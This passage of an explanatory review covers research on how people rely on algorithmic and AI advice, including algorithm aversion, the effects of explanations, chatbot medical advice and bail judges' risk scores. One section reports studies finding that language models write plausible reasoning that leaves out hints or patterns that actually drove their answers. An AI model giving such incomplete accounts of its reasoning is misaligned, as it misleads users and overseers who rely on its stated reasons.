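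A disappointing record can be a good reason to think less of an algorithm. If the hospital manager expected near-perfect forecasts and sees them miss by 20 admissions, she should lower her opinion of the algorithm. But she has to choose between forecasters, and if her own forecasts miss by 40, she should still use the algorithm. In the age-guessing experiment, a summary of the AI's accuracy did not change how much people relied on it. Here people saw the individual cases, and reliance fell. An honest track record includes every mistake, so showing it to people may not win them over.

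### A small power to adjust

The same researchers then looked for a way to get people to use an algorithm they knew to be imperfect. In the experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants were paid for accuracy and chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. If they chose the algorithm, some had to use its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them slightly.

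People who could adjust the algorithm's forecasts were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm, and they forecast better as a result. The size of the adjustment the researchers allowed made little difference. Participants seem to have wanted some say in the outcome, even if only a small one.

The remedy works because small adjustments can't make a forecast much worse. If the hospital manager may move the forecast by at most 10 admissions, she can make it at most 10 worse, whereas her own forecasts typically miss by 20 more than the algorithm's. But the limit also restricts useful corrections. The shop manager who learns that the school next door is closed needs to take 100 off the forecast, so a limit of 10 would make that knowledge almost useless. The remedy is also hard to apply to decisions with two options, such as whether to operate, because nobody can adjust the recommendation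 slightly.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites Sanders and Manrodt's 2003 survey of 240 firms, which found that many did not use algorithms for forecasting and that those that did made fewer errors. But firms that use algorithms may also be better run in other ways, so it is hard to say how much companies lose by avoiding them.

### Whose judgement the algorithm replaces

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants made an estimate, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, then received a number as advice and could revise their answer. Everyone in a given experiment got the same advice, but the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Those who thought it came from an algorithm relied on it more.

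The two sets of experiments differ in several ways that could account for the results.

| | Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) | Logg and colleagues (2019) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Had people seen errors?** | Some had | No |
| **Alternative to the algorithm** | Usually the participant's own forecasts | Usually other people's advice |
| **What people did** | Chose one forecaster for future cases | Revised an estimate after advice |
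| **Participants** | Lay people | Mostly lay people, with professionals in one experiment |

Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for the algorithm weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own, instead of between its estimate and another person's. So part of apparent algorithm aversion may be confidence in one's own judgment. A manager who prefers her own forecast to the algorithm's might also prefer it to a colleague's. If an experiment offers her only the algorithm's forecast as an alternative, we can't tell whether she distrusts algorithms or trusts her own judgment over any other source.

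In the forecasting tasks, professionals who made forecasts as part of their national security jobs gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Experts have better grounds than lay people for keeping their own estimates, but these experts overestimated that advantage.

The results are compatible. A person can give an algorithm's estimate more weight than a stranger's when she has no evidence of how accurate either is, and still abandon the algorithm for her own judgement after seeing it make a mistake.

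### The kind of task and the wish to be treated as an individual

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, such as recommending a date, than for tasks that seem objective, such as predicting share prices. When the researchers described a task as more objective, people became more willing to let an algorithm do it. The task itself hadn't changed, so these people were responding to their beliefs about what algorithms can do.

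In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less willing to use medical care from an AI than from a human, and would pay less for it. They traced this to *uniqueness neglect*, people's worry that an AI will overlook what is special about their case. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as tailored to the patient, or when people were choosing for someone else.

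A patient who worries that the algorithm lacks information about her circumstances may be right, as with the cough that an X-ray can't show. But missing information can't be the whole explanation, because people accepted an algorithm for a stranger even though it had no more information about the stranger than about them.

### Control against accuracy

People might also reject an algorithm because they want to make the decision themselves. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, separated this motive from dislike of algorithms. They asked people to choose between a human expert and an algorithm, and varied whether each would give advice or make the decision. People who wanted to keep control would be reluctant to let either one decide.

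In the first experiment, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income. Each adviser's estimated profit was either 3 or 21 percent. In the second, 210 people received a real pound to invest on similar terms. In the third, another 210 people imagined using a dating service whose matches were 75 or 95 percent accurate. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

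The table shows how much of the variation in these preferences came from what each adviser offered.

| | Higher profit or accuracy | Having the final say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Imagined investment** | 46% | 3% |
| **Real investment** | 46% | Less than 1% |
| **Imagined dating service** | 18% | 28% |

In both investment experiments, people based their choices on financial returns, and their average preference between human and algorithm did not differ significantly from the midpoint of 4. Dating was the only area where the final say mattered more than accuracy and where people leaned slightly towards the human, with an average of 3.5. Schaap and colleagues conclude that people have no general aversion to algorithms, and suggest dropping the label "algorithm aversion".

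The small effect of control in the investment experiment vanished when real money replaced imagined money, so the researchers' evidence that people give up accuracy for control rests on the dating experiment, which was hypothetical. The effect might shrink in dating too if people had to go on the dates. The comparison between domains also depends on the numbers the researchers chose, because a profit seven times larger is hard to turn down. Participants also knew what results each adviser would deliver, which people who receive unexplained advice usually don't know.

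### Averages over many experiments

In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) analysed 442 comparisons from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and also see no need for the decision to be personalised.

Cohen's *d* measures the size of a preference here. It is the average response to AI minus the average response to humans, divided by the standard deviation, so positive values favour AI. The value was 0.27 when both conditions held and −0.50 otherwise. If one randomly chosen person rated an AI and another rated a human, the AI would get the higher rating about 58 percent of the time at a *d* of 0.27, and the human would get it about 64 percent of the time at −0.50.

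The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down further.

| | Little need for personalisation | Strong need for personalisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AI seen as more capable** | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| **AI not seen as more capable** | −0.47 | −0.36 |

People resist AI about as much when one condition is unmet as when both are. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), an account of the research from one author's university, lists fraud detection and sorting large datasets as cases where people favour AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as cases where they resist it.

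Qin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, similar to the idea that people trust algorithms with objective tasks and humans with subjective ones. Thirteen raters scored all 93 kinds of decision in the data for how much they involve logic and how much they involve emotion. Neither score helped to predict when people would prefer AI. This counts against a simple division between logical and emotional decisions, though a decision that involves logic is not quite the same as an objective one.

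Effects vary widely around these averages. Even where both conditions hold, the researchers estimate that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie between −0.14 and 0.67, so some studies would still find a slight preference for humans. The two conditions also weren't randomly assigned across the 163 studies, which differ in many other respects.

The −0.50 figure also includes cases where people thought the human was more capable, and they will sometimes have been right, so it is not strictly a measure of algorithm aversion. The newest articles in the analysis date from 2022, so it covers almost nothing about the chatbots that people now use.

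Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 comparisons involving 119,358 people to see whether attitudes are changing. They found a small overall preference for humans (*d* = −0.15). With other features of the studies held constant, *d* rose by about 0.02 with each year of publication. If the trend is real and stays steady, it would take seven or eight years to erase a gap of that size. But researchers in different years tested different systems on different tasks, and a regression can only partly correct for that.

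Other results from the same analysis agree with those of the individual experiments. People accepted AI more when they thought it was more capable than humans, and less when it acted on its own instead of advising. They accepted it less for decisions that involved morality or private information. Acceptance was higher when good performance earned extra rewards. With other features held constant, acceptance was lower when researchers measured what people did rather than what they said. Only 7 of the 287 comparisons took place in real-world settings, so even the data on behaviour came mostly from experiments.

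Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion to algorithms and found a modest average benefit of 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, at 0.55 standard deviations. The most promising changes were telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

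Neither of these helps a person tell good advice from bad. A vendor could say that thousands of customers are satisfied whether or not its product works. Such methods will improve decisions on average if the advice is correct, but if it isn't, they will make people follow bad advice more closely.

### When events surprise the person

The same person may dismiss a strange recommendation one day and accept it another, though the research so far treats a preference as something a person brings to a task. In *Sensemaking and AI*, Di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026) studied what happens when people have just found out that their own way of thinking doesn't work.

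In one experiment, researchers gave participants four number puzzles. The first two had easy solutions that taught people to look for rising numbers. The third could be solved the same way, but the researchers told half the participants, chosen at random, that their answer was wrong. The fourth puzzle was 4, 12, blank, 28, blank. The natural answer is 20 and 36, adding 8 each time. Some participants could press a button to see an AI's suggestion, which was 40 and 36. The suggestion broke the rising pattern and came without an explanation, though the researchers said the tool had been 70 percent accurate in earlier tests.

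Among the 93 people who saw the suggestion, those whose previous answer had been marked right had 5.5 times the odds of dismissing it without serious thought. Those whose answer had been marked wrong had 3 times the odds of accepting it, though this estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 8.1). Only 27 of the 93 accepted the suggestion, so most people rejected it even after being marked wrong. Of the 27 who accepted it, 24 could not explain the answer, although the researchers had warned them that a correct answer without an explanation would earn only half the bonus.

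A second experiment suggests how this happens. Fifty students solved the puzzles while thinking aloud, and 11 accepted the AI's answer. Seven of those 11 spent all their remaining time trying to justify it and never looked for an answer of their own. One said, "I became obsessed with finding the pattern by looking at the solution."

People have good reason to give advice more weight after their own rule fails, because the failure is evidence against the rule. Here the evidence was false, but participants couldn't know that. The danger is that people also become more open to bad advice. In a third experiment, the researchers told all 163 participants that their third answer was wrong. On the fourth puzzle, 90 percent of those who worked without help gave a valid answer, compared with 65 percent of those who saw an AI suggestion that fitted no pattern.

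Di Prisco and Dello Russo used small puzzles with made-up feedback, whereas doctors and bankers have more at stake and more ways to check advice. If the pattern also holds for them, they are most likely to dismiss an unusual recommendation when it would be most useful, which is when everything seems normal but they have missed something. After a shock, they are more willing to accept the recommendation but less able to judge it.

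### Advice from chatbots

Unlike a bare number, a chatbot's advice comes in fluent prose, often with reasons that the user may be unable to check. Chatbots also *hallucinate*, producing plausible but false statements in the same confident style as true ones.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews how people respond to false answers from chatbots, especially those offered by organisations such as airlines or hospitals. It separates scepticism (realising that an answer may be wrong) from verification and reliance, since a customer can doubt an answer, fail to check it and follow it anyway. All 18 studies in its main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. So when someone follows a false answer, researchers often can't tell whether they never doubted it or doubted it but had no practical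 way to check. Few of the studies tested an organisation's own chatbot in actual use.

The usual response is a general warning, which appears to do little. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *"ChatGPT Can Make Mistakes" Warnings Fail*, ran a randomised trial with medical students and found that the standard warning made no difference to how they took diagnostic advice. Specific information looks more promising. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told people where an AI tended to fail, and people became better at catching its errors. This resembles the finding that the shop manager forecasts better once she knows which facts the algorithm uses.

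Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways to make people more cautious about advice: a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and a format that made users work out the answer for themselves. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally didn't help people to follow good advice and reject bad advice. Like Dr A, people may override an adviser often but in the wrong cases.

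Tully, Longoni and Appel found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025) that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it because it seems more magical to them. Qin and colleagues likewise found more aversion in countries with high levels of education and internet use. Some apparent resistance to technology may therefore come from knowing more about it.

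Good advice can fail even when no one is averse to it, and the clearest evidence of this comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios. Participants had to identify a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do next, such as whether to seek emergency care. Some had help from a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

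| | Models alone | People using the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Identified a relevant condition** | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| **Chose the right next step** | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group. If they had been able to give the model the full scenario and copy its answer, they would have named a relevant condition more than two and a half times as often as they did.

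Blanchard and colleagues attribute the gap in the table at least partly to the interaction between person and model, so the gap doesn't mean that people heard the right answer and refused it. A model tested alone is given the whole case, but a chatbot has only what its user tells it, and a user with a headache may not mention a stiff neck if she doesn't know it matters. She then has to recognise the important part of a long reply. Weight on advice can't capture either problem, because researchers who use it assume that the adviser has the facts and that the person knows what the advice is.

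The three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be better at asking users for details they have left out. More medical knowledge alone would not have helped much with naming the condition, since the models already named it correctly in 95 percent of cases when working without a person.

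## What an explanation adds and what it takes away

Researchers rarely test the common view that people would use correct advice properly if someone explained it to them. According to *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, a team at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory went through 18,254 papers on explainable AI, the field that tries to make algorithms' outputs understandable. Only 126, or 0.7 percent, backed their claims with tests on people.

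An explanation can help a person tell right advice from wrong, so that she follows more of the right advice and less of the wrong. It can also persuade her to follow more of both. A change in overall accuracy doesn't show which of these happened. In the earlier example, Dr A and Dr B each overrode the same algorithm 30 times and ended with 66 and 86 correct decisions out of 100. Suppose the software adds a persuasive explanation to every recommendation, and both doctors now override half as often, whether the recommendation is right or wrong. Dr A rises to 73 correct decisions and Dr B falls to 83, though neither has become any better or worse at spotting a mistake. If further persuasion stopped them overriding altogether, both would score 80, the same as the algorithm. To get past 80, Dr A would need an explanation that showed which recommendations were wrong.

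### Reasons from a fallible adviser

Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, measured the effect of explanations separately for right and wrong advice. They gave 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 cases each. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and could then revise their division. Some students, chosen at random, also saw clinical reasons for the advice, such as the symptoms that pointed to appendicitis, while the rest saw only the advice. GPT-4o was right in about 73 percent of cases, and students earned more for better final answers.

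Explanations raised the probability that students gave to the true diagnosis from 87.4 to 93.7 percent when the AI's advice was right, and lowered it from 14.3 to 9.4 percent when the advice was wrong. The effect was largest where the student and the AI disagreed.

| Student's first diagnosis | AI's advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
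| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Before any advice, the students in the third row had assigned the true diagnosis a probability of about 80 percent. The recommendation alone caused most of the drop from that figure, and the explanation lowered it further.

The researchers also worked out how accurate the AI would have to be for Bayes' rule to justify each revision. If a student gives a diagnosis probability *p*, and an AI with accuracy *μ* recommends it, the new probability should be

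*pμ* / (*pμ* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *μ*)/4),

where the 4 spreads the AI's errors evenly over the other four diagnoses. A student who starts at 40 percent should move to about 88 percent if the AI is 73 percent accurate. When the advice was right, students with explanations revised as if the AI were 88 percent accurate, which would take this student to 95 percent. Students without explanations revised as if it were 84 percent accurate, so they already gave the bare advice too much weight. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 79 and 76 percent. Explanations therefore added three or four points of unearned credit in both cases. (The calculation assumes that students and the AI err independently, which is doubtful when both read the same case description.)

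The paper is a draft, and its abstract puts the help at 4.3 points and the harm at 4.6, which differs from its main table. Only the table's figures fit the overall gain of just over 3 points that Khanna and colleagues also report. By those figures, explanations raised average accuracy over all the cases from about 68 to about 71 percent. A student who always put all 100 points on the AI's diagnosis would have scored 73 percent. So explanations helped these students on average, but by moving their answers closer to the AI's. If the effects stayed the same size, explanations would do more good than harm for any AI that was right more than 44 percent of the time.

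### Persuasive narratives

The same pattern appears among people with no medical training. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which lay people and primary care doctors judged images of skin lesions. A written explanation from a language model improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4 percent when the AI was right, more than the prediction alone did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 percent with the explanation and 14.6 percent with the prediction alone.

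In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. They saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with a narrative explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations made participants follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. Finding out after every case whether they had answered correctly didn't teach participants to discount a well-written argument. Exploratory analyses suggest that the more persuasive explanations may also have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

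In a pilot study of peer-to-peer lending, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues explained each AI recommendation by showing the predicted result of every option, such as the profit in dollars (*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, 2022). These explanations led lay participants to rely on the AI more, especially when it was wrong.

The clearest test outside the laboratory is *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 228 evaluators screened 48 real submissions to an MIT Solve competition for projects with social benefits. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to advance or reject the submission, and some also read a narrative giving the AI's reasons. Over 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19 percent more likely to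 side with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the evaluators who worked alone. Evaluators who read the narrative followed the AI more often than those who saw only the recommendation, but their decisions were no better.

Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports a worse result for narratives from a later version of the paper. Bare recommendations improved decisions, but recommendations with narratives did not, because evaluators who read the narratives too often followed mistaken advice to reject ideas. The researchers think these evaluators relied on the persuasive text instead of checking the advice, so they stopped making the overrides that would have corrected the AI. A rejection counted as mistaken if an independent expert panel would have advanced the idea, and nobody yet knows which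 ideas will succeed. The two versions differ on whether the narrative group did better than people working alone, but in both, the narratives increased compliance without improving accuracy.

An explanation may also discourage people from challenging a decision someone else has made. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports an experiment in which 859 British adults were asked to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with AI's help. On a seven-point scale, their intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation and 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked. Participants had no way to know whether the ruling was right. If real litigants respond the same way, explanations will prevent some pointless appeals and some that would have corrected a mistake.

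### Displayed reasoning and private information

People often use private information to recognize that a recommendation is wrong. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people still use this information after reading an AI's reasoning.

The study's 752 participants played hiring managers. They studied ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 new candidates. They judged each candidate alone first, then again after seeing a recommendation from the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had ratings of education and experience. For the last 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, which mattered more to the correct answer than either of the others. The researchers told them the AI didn't have this rating. Depending on their group, participants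 saw no reasoning, one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, or three.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Agreed with the AI, without private information** | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| **Agreed with the AI, with private information** | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| **Gain in accuracy from private information** | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

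All three groups used what they knew about personality fit, but those who had read the AI's reasoning used that knowledge less. Brief reasoning had about the same effect as extensive reasoning.

The last row slightly overstates the harm. It compares accuracy in the last 20 rounds with accuracy in the first 20, and reasoning had modestly improved accuracy in the early rounds, when the AI was more accurate than participants and following it helped. This left less room for improvement later. The agreement rates are stronger evidence, since reasoning raised agreement with the AI by about 4 points in the rounds where participants had most reason to disagree, compared with 1 or 2 points in the others.

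This result can be reconciled with the experiment in which forecasters made smaller errors once they knew which facts an algorithm used. Those forecasters were given a list of facts with no argument for any particular forecast, whereas Chen and colleagues' participants already knew which fact the AI lacked and were also given an argument for its answer. A shop manager can use a note saying "school closures not included", but several paragraphs on why sales should reach 300 may make her forget that the school is closed.

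### Understanding an algorithm well enough to reject it

Explanations can also make people follow advice less. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a large fashion company, where employees decided how many of each product to send to each store. They received recommendations from one of two algorithms that performed about equally well, but they could understand how only one of them worked. When employees felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more of the recommendations from the algorithm they couldn't understand and made better decisions with it.

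DeStefano and colleagues concluded from interviews that employees who could follow an algorithm's logic overestimated how well they understood the underlying process, and so rejected good recommendations. They call this *overconfident troubleshooting*. For example, an employee who sees that a rule depends on recent sales can easily think of a reason why last week's sales shouldn't count, whereas an employee who can't see the rule has nothing so specific to object to.

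Opacity worked in the uninterpretable algorithm's favour, but employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it. The researchers think this made employees readier to accept advice they couldn't understand. A hospital that installed an opaque algorithm without involving such colleagues might not see the same result.

People acted on a similar objection in laboratory research described in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business. An AI system used 134,436 biographies to predict whether each person was a teacher or a professor, and participants saw which words had influenced a prediction. They were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override it when the highlighted words were ones like "he" or "she" rather than "research". Their suspicion of gender bias was reasonable, but it gave them no information about the person's actual job,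 and these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

### Explanations that people can check

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from tasks where the explanation makes the answer easy to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Solving a large maze takes much more effort than checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall. When the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check, people followed fewer wrong answers than when they were given the answer alone. The benefit shrank or disappeared when the explanation was hard to check.

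Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. Their participants relied less on wrong answers when more money was at stake. On this account, people who accept advice without reading the reasons may be saving effort, although some have other motives. The loan reviewers in Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026), for example, skipped explanations more often when their bonuses depended on repayment.

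*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that a person working with an AI can be more accurate than either alone only if she accepts its right answers and rejects enough of its wrong ones. She therefore needs evidence about whether a particular answer is right, but most explanations describe how the model works or which inputs it weighed. A loan officer who learns that a model gave great weight to an applicant's income still doesn't know whether the applicant will repay. The paper adds that most decisions can't be easily verified, whatever the explanation.

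Their argument explains why the maze experiments had different results from those on hiring and innovation. It also suggests which explanations are useful. If a chatbot cites the contract page that supports its answer, a lawyer can look it up, but a description of the chatbot's general approach to contracts gives the lawyer nothing to look up.

But an explanation can be useful without verifying anything. The list of facts behind a sales forecast helped forecasters see where to apply their own knowledge, although it didn't show that the forecast was right. Verification can also be a matter of degree. In the skin-lesion study, doctors resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgement much better than lay people did. Doctors given written explanations were no more accurate than with the bare prediction, but their confidence matched their accuracy better. They could compare the text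 with the image, which isn't possible for someone who doesn't know what an irregular border looks like.

Even people who can check the advice may read the explanation instead. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an experiment that tracked the eye movements of people using an AI to plan nurses' shifts. Explanations drew their attention away from the shift plan they had to judge. Participants liked the explanations, but these did not significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they felt.

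Explanations seem to work better between humans. Khanna and colleagues discuss a 2024 study by Graeber, Roth and Schesch, which found that when people explain financial answers to one another, the explanations help right answers spread more than wrong ones. People with the right answer tend to give richer explanations, so listeners can use the quality of an explanation to help judge the answer. Khanna and colleagues found no comparable difference in richness between the AI's explanations of right and wrong diagnoses. A listener who has learned from human advisers to trust good explanations will be misled by an AI that explains its wrong answers as richly as its right ones.

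### Stated reasons and the computation behind an answer

A language model's stated reasoning may also fail to describe how it reached its answer. The model generates text piece by piece, calculating each piece from everything written so far. If it answers before explaining, it writes the explanation to fit the answer it has already given. If it writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning can affect the answer, but so can parts of the prompt that the reasoning leaves out.

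*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model's explanation can leave out something that influenced its answer. Models were given sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always option (A). They then became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, and wrote plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar test on models trained to reason at length before answering. Researchers added hints about the answer to the questions. In most cases where a hint changed a model's answer, its written reasoning didn't mention the hint. Newer models may disclose more, but a reader can't tell from a single explanation whether it is complete.

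The reasoning a user sees may be even further from the model's computation. For their experiment, Chen and colleagues streamlined Gemini's original reasoning text to imitate the abbreviated reasoning that commercial chatbots display.

This matters when the reader wants to know whether the model's method is sound, but not much when the reader can check the reasons directly, as with the steps of a mathematical proof. Suppose a lender reads that a model refused an applicant because of her debts. He can confirm the debts, but he can't conclude that her postcode played no part.

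### When correct advice loses something by being unexplained

In the earlier example, the doctor is right in 70 cases out of 100 and the algorithm in 85. If she never knows better than the algorithm, can't check its recommendations and already follows them all, she loses nothing by not getting an explanation.

If a decision-maker often overrides an accurate algorithm, an explanation might persuade her to stop, which would improve her decisions. Fok and Weld allow for this use where rules require a human to decide but the AI is more accurate. However, the same kind of explanation would also persuade her to follow a worse algorithm. Making the advice more persuasive is safe only after someone has established from a track record that it is correct.

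The doctor does lose something without an explanation if it would have let her catch mistakes. If it exposed 5 of the algorithm's 15 errors in 100 cases and never led her to reject a right answer, she would be right 90 times instead of 85. At five minutes a case, checking would take her more than eight hours and prevent five mistakes. That is worthwhile if each mistake could mean an unnecessary operation, but not if it means a repeat blood test. Where she has information the algorithm lacked, a list of the facts it used may give her most of what she needs, without the reading time or persuasive effect of a full argument.

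A missing explanation can do more harm to the people who build, buy or audit an algorithm than to the person taking its advice. A program that reads scans might learn to rely on a marker that one hospital prints on images of its sickest patients. It would have an excellent track record there but fail at a hospital that doesn't use the marker, and a doctor couldn't discover this from any single recommendation. Fok and Weld note that developers have used explanations to find such false patterns, and suggest that explanations may be better suited to this work than to individual decisions.

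People can sometimes learn from an explanation and apply it to later cases. A doctor who copies a correct diagnosis helps one patient, but if the explanation shows her a sign she has been overlooking, she can look for it in patients whose scans the algorithm never analyzes.

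## What professionals do with advice they may overrule

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew the right answers and could score every decision to follow or reject advice. Professionals who use algorithms at work usually have the final say, but it is harder to find out whether their overrides help, because judges and hiring managers, for example, often never learn what would have happened if they had decided the other way.

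### What an override has to achieve

Suppose an adviser makes recommendations in 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 850 right. A professional who follows all of them is right 85 percent of the time. If she instead overrides 200 recommendations, 150 of which were right, she corrects 50 errors and introduces 150, so her accuracy falls to 75 percent.

| Overrides in 1,000 cases | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Final accuracy |
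| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 85% |
| 200 picked at random | 170 | 30 | 71% |
| 200, as in the example | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| 200, half of them justified | 100 | 100 | 85% |
| 200, three-fifths of them justified | 80 | 120 | 89% |

The professional in the example is better than chance at spotting mistakes, since a quarter of the recommendations she rejects are wrong, compared with 15 percent of all recommendations. She would still be more accurate if she overrode nothing, because overriding raises accuracy only if more than half of the recommendations she rejects are wrong.

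Private information must be strong to justify overriding an accurate adviser. An adviser with 85 percent accuracy is right 5.7 times as often as it is wrong, so a fact it lacks justifies an override only if that fact is more than 5.7 times as common in cases where the adviser is wrong as in cases where it is right. Suppose a fact appears in 40 percent of the cases where the adviser is wrong and 10 percent of the cases where it is right. The fact is informative, but a professional who overrides whenever she sees it will reject 85 right recommendations and 60 wrong ones in every 1,000, and her accuracy will fall from 85 to 82.5 percent. With a 95 percent accurate adviser, the fact would have to be more than 19 times as common.

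Both kinds of mistake count equally in these figures. The standard is lower where following wrong advice would do more harm than rejecting right advice.

### When nobody sees the other outcome

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. Many courts give the judge a score for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. The judge can overrule the algorithm by freeing someone it would have jailed or by jailing someone it would have freed. The court finds out how the defendant behaves after release only in the first case, because a jailed defendant has no chance to miss a court date.

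Researchers can't fix this by looking only at the people whom judges release. Suppose 100 defendants have low risk scores and 15 of them would misbehave if freed. A perceptive judge jails 20 of the 100, including 10 of the 15. Of the 80 released, only 5 misbehave, or about 6 percent. An analyst who used that figure to predict what would happen if the algorithm freed all 100 would underestimate the misconduct rate by about 9 percentage points, because the low figure partly reflects the judge's skill in choosing whom to jail.

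*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where no one could observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, depending on whether all, some or none of those defendants are assumed to have misbehaved.

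They narrowed the range by using the way the court assigns cases. People arrested at about the same time are assigned to judges almost at random, so the judges see similar mixes of defendants. If one judge releases nearly everyone with a score below some cutoff, the researchers can see from her cases how that whole group behaves, including the people other judges would have jailed. If no judge is that lenient, they can plot each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate among those she released, draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100 percent. By repeating this for different cutoffs, they can estimate how much misconduct would follow at any release rate if the algorithm decided alone.

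They then compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among the people she released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share.

Holding the release rate fixed separates two reasons for overriding. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskiest, but wants to free more people, has an effect of zero. Her effect is positive or negative only if she ranks defendants differently, and its sign shows whose ranking is better. The method depends on the line staying straight beyond the most lenient judges, but many judges in this court released a large share of defendants, so the researchers didn't have to extend it far.

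### Bail judges and risk scores

In a 2018 simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that letting an algorithm decide whom to jail before trial could cut crime by up to 24 percent without jailing more people. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, point out that such simulations replace the judge with the algorithm, but in real courts the judge still decides.

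Angelova and colleagues examined how 62 judges used that freedom in 37,855 cases decided between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm was a points system based on facts such as age and earlier arrests. The judges had been trained in it and could see all its factors, so it was closer to Burgess's count of parolees' favourable factors than to a neural network.

The algorithm recommended jail in about 16 percent of cases. The judges overrode 54 percent of those recommendations and 12 percent of the recommendations to release, or 18 percent overall.

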